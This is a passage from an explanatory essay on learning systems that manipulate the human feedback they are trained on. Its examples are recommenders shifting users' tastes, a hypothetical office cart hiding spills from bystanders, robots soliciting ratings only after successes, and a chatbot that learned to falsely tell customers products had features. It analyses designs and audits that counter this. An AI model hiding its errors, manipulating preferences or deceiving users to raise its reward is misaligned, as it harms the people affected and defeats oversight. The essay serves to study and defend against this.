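*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose tastes change with what they see. Users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving others towards those tastes. The paper compares a recommender that maximises immediate engagement with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. It scores the items users chose by their preferences at the time, by their original preferences, and by the preferences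 they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Preferences used to score the chosen items | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored 31% higher than the short-sighted one on the usual measure, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by people's original preferences. The short-sighted recommender also shifted people's tastes, but less. Training with a penalty largely prevented the shift, but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%.

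Both studies are simulations whose designers gave the recommender the ability to change people. They show that a learner will use that ability, but not how easily real preferences change. The Twitter study by Milli and colleagues surveyed real users only once, so it couldn't show whether the algorithm had changed what they wanted.

The results apply only loosely to robots. A recommender can choose from thousands of articles to influence someone, while a cart in a corridor has a few seconds and can communicate very little. The cart could still change what people consider normal, since office workers may get used to it passing too close and sincerely object less. Unlike with the failed booking, there would be no hidden error to discover, because people would see exactly what the cart did.

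### Robots that change their own feedback

Robots in studies of human reactions have rarely had the chance to learn to hide their errors. The hallway coffee robot, the dancing robot and the white box at the puddle didn't learn from anyone's response, and the simulated arm was trained only on old recordings of brain signals. The Robotaxi bus learned from live facial reactions, but it could only choose which objects to drive towards, and its observers had agreed to watch. These experiments could not easily have produced a robot that hides its errors, so they provide little evidence that robots won't learn to do so.

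Luo and colleagues' robot arm had more incentive to hide from its operator, because it lost a point whenever the operator stepped in, but it still learned its task. The operator was watching closely, and an arm fixed to a table can't move out of sight, so doing the task properly was probably the easiest way to avoid interventions. The result suggests that training on reactions can work well when hiding is difficult, but a cart that moves around an office has more ways to hide.

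Short studies could also miss suppression if it occurred. The coffee robot made only 43 errors in about three weeks. If it had adopted a friendlier manner halfway through, and this had cut the share of errors that drew a visible reaction from 98% to 90%, the second half would have had about two fewer reactions than the first. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that a robot can change the feedback it gets without performing any differently. Candon analysed data from 71 people who rated a Nao robot "good job" or "bad job" while playing Space Invaders with it. In two of the six games, the robot reminded them to give feedback, either before or after it first crossed the screen to help them. In the ten seconds after the earlier reminder, players who heard it gave 22.27 ratings a minute. Players due to get the later reminder gave 6.85 a minute at the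 same point in the game, although the robot was playing the same way.

The reminder may not account for the whole gap. The two groups had given feedback at different rates in the first two games, before anyone heard a reminder. Candon adjusted for four characteristics that could explain this, such as how much feedback people gave in the tutorial, but chose them after finding the difference. The reminder's effect also faded. In the ten seconds after a reminder, players gave an average of 19.78 ratings a minute in the first game with reminders and 14.24 in the second. Over whole games, the timing of the reminder made no significant difference.

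The robot's choice of words also affected people's opinions of it. It said "we" and "the team" to half the players and "I" to the other half. This didn't change how many ratings they gave, but players who heard "we" rated the robot as more proficient (6.77 out of 7, compared with 6.35) and less annoying (1.82, compared with 2.40), although its skill at the game was the same. A robot whose reward depended on such opinions could increase that reward by changing its pronouns.

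Candon's robot didn't learn from the ratings, but a robot that did could have increased its reward by asking for more of them. Since 83.5% of the ratings were positive, counting "good job" as +1 and "bad job" as −1 would make the average rating worth 0.67. If that share stayed the same after a reminder, ten seconds at the higher rate would be worth about 2.5 points and ten seconds at the lower rate about 0.8. The robot could get even more reward by asking only when things had gone well. A cart could similarly learn to ask "How was your coffee?" after a smooth delivery and to leave quietly after a spill. This would distort the ratings from people who order coffee, but it would do less to hide bystanders' reactions, because bystanders react without being asked.

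## Designing and testing against suppressed reactions

An office cart can get a higher reward by hiding its splashes than by preventing them, because only recorded reactions lower its reward. Designers have four main ways to change that. They can estimate how many harms went unrecorded, score the cart as if people could still see it as well as before, ask people for their judgement once the consequences are known, or stop using reactions as a reward. All four need information about harm that does not come from spontaneous reactions.

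The calculations below reuse the earlier example, with a penalty of 10 per recorded reaction. Careful driving cuts harm from 20% to 5% of trips but subtracts 0.8 from the reward. Hiding cuts the display probability from 80% to 10% and subtracts 0.3.

### Estimating the harms that went unrecorded

A system that treats reactions as evidence has to decide what silence means, and the answer depends on the person. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to train an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield, using keys for reward and punishment. The largest group, 125 participants, usually rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones, so their silence suggests that the dog was wrong. Another 93 usually responded to both. Only six mainly punished mistakes, and their silence suggests that the dog was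 right.

The model gives each trainer a probability μ⁺ of staying silent after a move that looks right to them and μ⁻ after one that looks wrong. With a probability ε that the trainer misjudges the move, the chance of silence is

- after a correct move: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
- after a wrong move: εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

If a trainer misjudges 20% of moves (ε = 0.2), rewards every move they judge correct and never punishes, silence is four times as likely after a wrong move as after a correct one (0.8 against 0.2). One version of the algorithm estimated each trainer's habits during training, and its dog learned all twelve correct responses in 50% of sessions. With a version that assumed people nearly always respond, the dog learned all twelve in 23%.

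These trainers were teaching deliberately, and their habits didn't depend on where the dog went. A cart's route affects whether anyone reacts, so its software needs a separate display probability for each behaviour. If h is the probability of harm and d the display probability, the chance that a trip without a recorded reaction harmed somebody is

h(1 − d) / (1 − hd)

For the unchanged cart this is about 5%, and for the hiding cart about 18%. Per hundred trips, the hiding cart has 2 recorded harms and an expected 18 unrecorded ones, which add up to the true total of 20. Inverse propensity weighting gives the same total by dividing the 2 recorded harms by 0.1. Hiding then has a total penalty and cost of 2.3 per trip, compared with 1.3 for careful driving, so the cart drives carefully.

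Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to chatbots in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. Users copy an answer only if they like it and bother to copy it, so the researchers' method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to predict whether users like an answer and another to predict whether they act. They tested it on copying behavior simulated from existing ratings. On one dataset, ImplicitRM explained 52% of the variation in people's true preferences, compared with 15% for a model that treated every uncopied answer as disliked. All the methods did worse when fewer satisfied users copied answers, but ImplicitRM's lead was largest in those cases.

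ImplicitRM is guaranteed to give unbiased results only if its estimates of who liked an answer and who acted are already correct. These estimates are hard to get right because the data show only the product of the probabilities of liking and acting, and recorded reactions to a cart have the same ambiguity. ImplicitRM also treats every copied answer as a sign of approval, whereas many frowns near a cart have nothing to do with the cart.

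An outdated estimate of the display probability can also make training favour hiding. Suppose the engineers measure a display probability of 0.8 before training and keep using it after the cart has learned to hide. They would estimate that the hiding cart harms people on 2.5% of trips, half the careful cart's rate, and hiding would again score higher, by 0.55 to 1.3. They have to measure the display probability again whenever the cart's behaviour changes, using harms they know about from another source. Both of these studies ran entirely in software, with no robot that could move out of sight.

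### Scoring the cart as if people could still see it

Another approach lets the cart affect who sees it but does not reward it for doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of an agent's environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and deliberately changing it can easily do damage. Their main example is people's preferences. A path-specific objective calculates the agent's reward as if the delicate part had developed without the agent's influence, but counts the agent's effects on everything else as usual.

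They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to get past. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, they calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path. The short route then counts as blocked even if the agent pushes the person away, so the agent takes the long one.

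For the cart, the delicate part would be people's attention and willingness to react. The software would score every option using the original display probability of 0.8.

| | Harm | Display probability used in the score | Other cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Careful driving | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Hiding | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

Careful driving scores highest. Hiding always scores lower than unchanged driving because it subtracts 0.3 and adds nothing. If the original display probability had been below about 53%, careful driving would also have scored lower than unchanged driving, and the cart would have carried on as before.

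The engineers also need a way to fill in the harm column. When the cart passes someone from behind, there is no live reaction to correct, so they need a model that predicts how people would have reacted to the same manoeuvre in full view. Such predictions are still weak. Zhou and colleagues' models, which used movements alone to assess a robot's driving, were right on 63% of clips. If the display probability is frozen, the cart also gets no credit for calming people down, even when being upset was most of the harm.

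The choice of baseline also matters. Farquhar and colleagues suggest several, including one that fixes the delicate part at its current state when each decision is made. With that baseline, a cart could not gain by distracting people, but it could still take advantage of people already looking at their phones. Scoring every trip at the original 0.8 avoids this.

A more basic limit of the theory is that experiments on the real system generally can't determine an agent's path-specific reward once its actions have consequences over several steps. The cart's earlier moves affect both how much harm it does later and who is watching, and people can't both see the cart and not see it on the same trip. Engineers would need a simulator or strong assumptions about cause and effect.

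Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in the ice cream problem and in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. In the recommender, they treated users' preferences as delicate. Preferences then drifted more slowly, accuracy hardly fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them. The method removes the incentive to change people, but its actions can still change them as a side effect. A cart might likewise keep driving behind the desks because that route is shorter.

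### Asking after the consequences are known

People can give misleading feedback because they don't yet know how things will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers who could not see all of a product's features. A chatbot trained on ratings from the end of each conversation learned to tell customers who needed a feature, such as 8K resolution, that televisions had it when they did not. Ratings rose during training while the customers' purchases got worse.

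An alternative, hindsight simulation, delays the judge's rating of the chatbot until a language model has simulated what happens after the customer decides, such as the customer discovering that the television isn't 8K. The simulator can work without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by making false promises.

Language models played the customers and judges during training, but 200 real people then tried the resulting chatbots.

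| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The true value was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. Immediate ratings would have shown no meaningful difference between a chatbot that usually helped people and one that often misled them.

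An office could do something similar without a simulator by asking people about the cart at the end of the day. A woman who smiled at it in the morning may feel differently after a colleague slips in the puddle it left by the lift. Waiting adds much less for the man with coffee on his sleeve, who knew about the spill at once. The office would also need a record of whom the cart passed and how to reach them, and somebody would have to find the puddle and connect it to the cart.

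Simulating the consequences would avoid the wait, but the simulator would have to predict where coffee spreads and who will walk through it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not capture long chains of events. Their experiments covered shopping, restaurant and course advice. Checking whether a choice met a stated requirement in those settings is much easier than working out how a cart affected people in a crowded corridor.

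### Using a reaction only to ask a question

The remaining option is to let a frown prompt a question without using it as the reward. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* describes a robot arm that did this with live users, fetching parts while they built a small bench and, in a separate task, packing food and office supplies into boxes. The system used a camera to track facial movements and a language model to detect ambiguous remarks such as "you missed it". If the person's face suggested an error for more than half of a four-second window, and the arm had moved within the last three seconds, the arm paused and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?"

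The study compared 14 people using this robot with 14 using one that waited for them to report errors. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* gives these results:

| | Waits for reports | Also asks when people react |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay in the bench task | 11.22 seconds | 8.98 seconds |
| Average delay in the packing task | 6.74 seconds | 4.78 seconds |
| Errors detected in the bench task | 100% | 100% |
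| Errors detected in the packing task | 91.7% | 100% |

With the robot that asked, participants' reactions triggered 38.5% of detections in the bench task and 53.8% in the packing task, and participants reported the rest themselves. They were also more satisfied with how this robot handled errors. But the percentages cover only errors that participants noticed, and each person made only one visit of about 50 minutes.

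People didn't seem to mind unnecessary questions, and one person thought the robot was asking because it was unsure. But some felt uncomfortable telling it that it had made a mistake. When someone answered that there was no problem, the robot temporarily became less sensitive to that person's facial reactions, so a polite user could teach it to overlook real errors.

Questions would be more of a nuisance in a corridor, because most of a current detector's alarms there would be false. The cart could instead send unclear cases to a reviewer, but that helps only if someone reviews them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, an audit by the inspector general of the US health department, found that hospitals investigated few of the harms they did record. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that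 they investigated 17 of the 48 cases for which the auditors had enough information.

Keeping reactions out of the reward doesn't remove every incentive to hide, because each question still delays the cart. If hiding lowers the reward by 0.3 points per trip and prevents 14 questions per hundred trips, it increases the total reward once the delay from each question would lower it by more than about 2.1 points.

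The incentive to hide harms also returns if the cart loses points for harms that reviewers confirm. A hidden harm triggers no review, so the hiding cart would have 2 confirmed harms per hundred trips, compared with 16 for the unchanged cart. Designers can avoid this by penalizing only harms confirmed in trips they select for review at random. If they review one trip in ten and deduct 100 points for each confirmed harm, the cart loses an average of 10 points per harm whether or not anyone frowned. Training would be slower because penalties would be rare and large. Reactions could still alert engineers to urgent problems.

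Of the four approaches, only this one has evidence from a physical robot responding to people in real time. The arm stood at a table with its user always in view and did not learn a new policy from the answers, so the study didn't test whether a robot would learn to avoid being questioned.

### Counting reactions per harm

Whichever design an office chooses, it can test whether fewer complaints mean less harm. The test compares recorded reactions with harms that somebody has identified independently:

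1. Before training, select 200 trips at random.
2. Establish which of them harmed someone, without using the cart's record of reactions. Sources could include a spill sensor, a fixed camera that the cart's software cannot access, and short interviews. Reviewers should not know which version of the software was running.
3. Count how many of those harms also produced a reaction that the cart recorded, and divide by the number of harms.
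4. Repeat all of this after training.

| | Harms in 200 trips | Harms with a recorded reaction | Reactions per harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 32 | 0.8 |
| After training, careful cart | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| After training, hiding cart | 40 | 4 | 0.1 |

Complaints fall by 75% with the careful cart and by 88% with the hiding cart, but only the hiding cart's ratio changes. The ratio directly estimates the display probability, so it should include only reactions to confirmed harms. If people frowned at their phones on 5% of the harmless trips and the office counted those frowns, the ratio would be 1.0 before training and about 1.75 for the careful cart.

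Hospital inspectors have done much the same thing. For HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, reviewers examined the medical records of 770 randomly selected patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The hospitals' own systems had missed about half of the harms the reviewers found. An earlier audit, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, put the captured share at 14%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one also covers other kinds of monitoring. Still, if a hospital's capture rate rose from 14% to 50%, it would record more than three times as many harms even if the number of actual harms stayed the same.

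Two hundred trips are enough to detect blatant hiding. With 4 reactions to 40 harms after training, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 4% to 23%, far below the interval of 65% to 90% before training, when there were 32 reactions to 40 harms. A smaller change is harder to detect. If the ratio fell from 0.8 to 0.6, comparing 40 harms from each period would find a significant difference only about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the office would need about 80 harms per period, which takes 400 trips per period if the cart harms someone on 20% of them and 1,600 if it does so on 5%. Hiding is therefore hardest to rule out for a careful cart. At the 5% rate, 200 trips would produce about 10 harms, and 8 reactions to 10 harms are compatible with any ratio from 49% to 94%.

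### Innocent reasons for a falling ratio

People can react less because they are used to the robot. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues, 2025), 42 people directed a "trainee robot", played by actors, as it sorted twelve items of clothing. For 26 of them, the actors deliberately made six mistakes. Reactions usually weakened from one mistake to the next. One participant laughed, smiled and leaned towards the robot after the first, but by the fourth only smiled and said "ok". In *Calling for Backup* (2026), children whose robot repeatedly failed to understand them took longer to respond each time, and some stopped interacting with it. Even without failures, people can get used to working beside a robot in about 30 minutes, according to *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023).

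The ratio can also rise without any change in the robot. Liu and colleagues cite research in which people first looked confused, then became visibly frustrated as a robot kept failing. If frustration builds while a cart is learning to hide, the two effects on the ratio could partly cancel out.

The office could separate these causes by alternating the old and new software over the same weeks. If the ratio drops to 0.5 under both versions, people have probably become used to the cart. If it stays at 0.8 under the old version and falls to 0.1 under the new one, the new software is much more likely to be responsible. But this comparison fails if the new version has worn people down so much that they stop reacting to the old one too. The office should therefore also test both versions on a floor where nobody has encountered the cart, as a subject-independent test uses people new to a detector.

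A change in the type of harm can have the same effect. Suppose half of the harms are splashes, of which 95% produce a recorded reaction, and half are blocked doorways, of which 65% do. The overall ratio is 0.8. If the cart stops splashing people, the ratio falls to 0.65, even though the cart has improved and is not hiding any harms. The office should therefore compare ratios separately for each type of harm. Hospitals' records have a similar bias. Fierce Healthcare notes that hospitals were more likely to miss harms from surgery and other procedures, but no more likely to capture severe harms than temporary ones.

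### Harms that the audit can miss

Interviews don't depend on the cart's camera, but the cart's behaviour may still influence people's answers. In an online study for *REX* (2024), a robot's attempts to repair and explain a failure strongly affected people's trust and satisfaction. The robot often blamed the problem on something else, such as unclear instructions from the user. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) cites earlier work in which people forgave a robot more easily if it acknowledged its mistake with friendly humour. Some of Barnard and colleagues' participants apologised to the trainee robot for mistakes it had made on purpose. It is therefore safer to ask people whether any coffee landed on them than whether the cart behaved well.

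The audit also depends on what counts as harm. HHS OIG found that hospital staff had often left out events because they did not consider them harmful, usually because they defined harm narrowly. Similarly, an office that counts only spills will miss everyone who had to jump aside.

Some harms escape both the cart's camera and the auditors. Suppose training cuts the number of harms the auditors can detect from 40 to 10, but the cart now leaves 30 small puddles that dry before anyone connects them with a colleague's fall. The auditors would find 8 reactions to 10 harms, the same result they would get for a cart that caused only those 10 harms.
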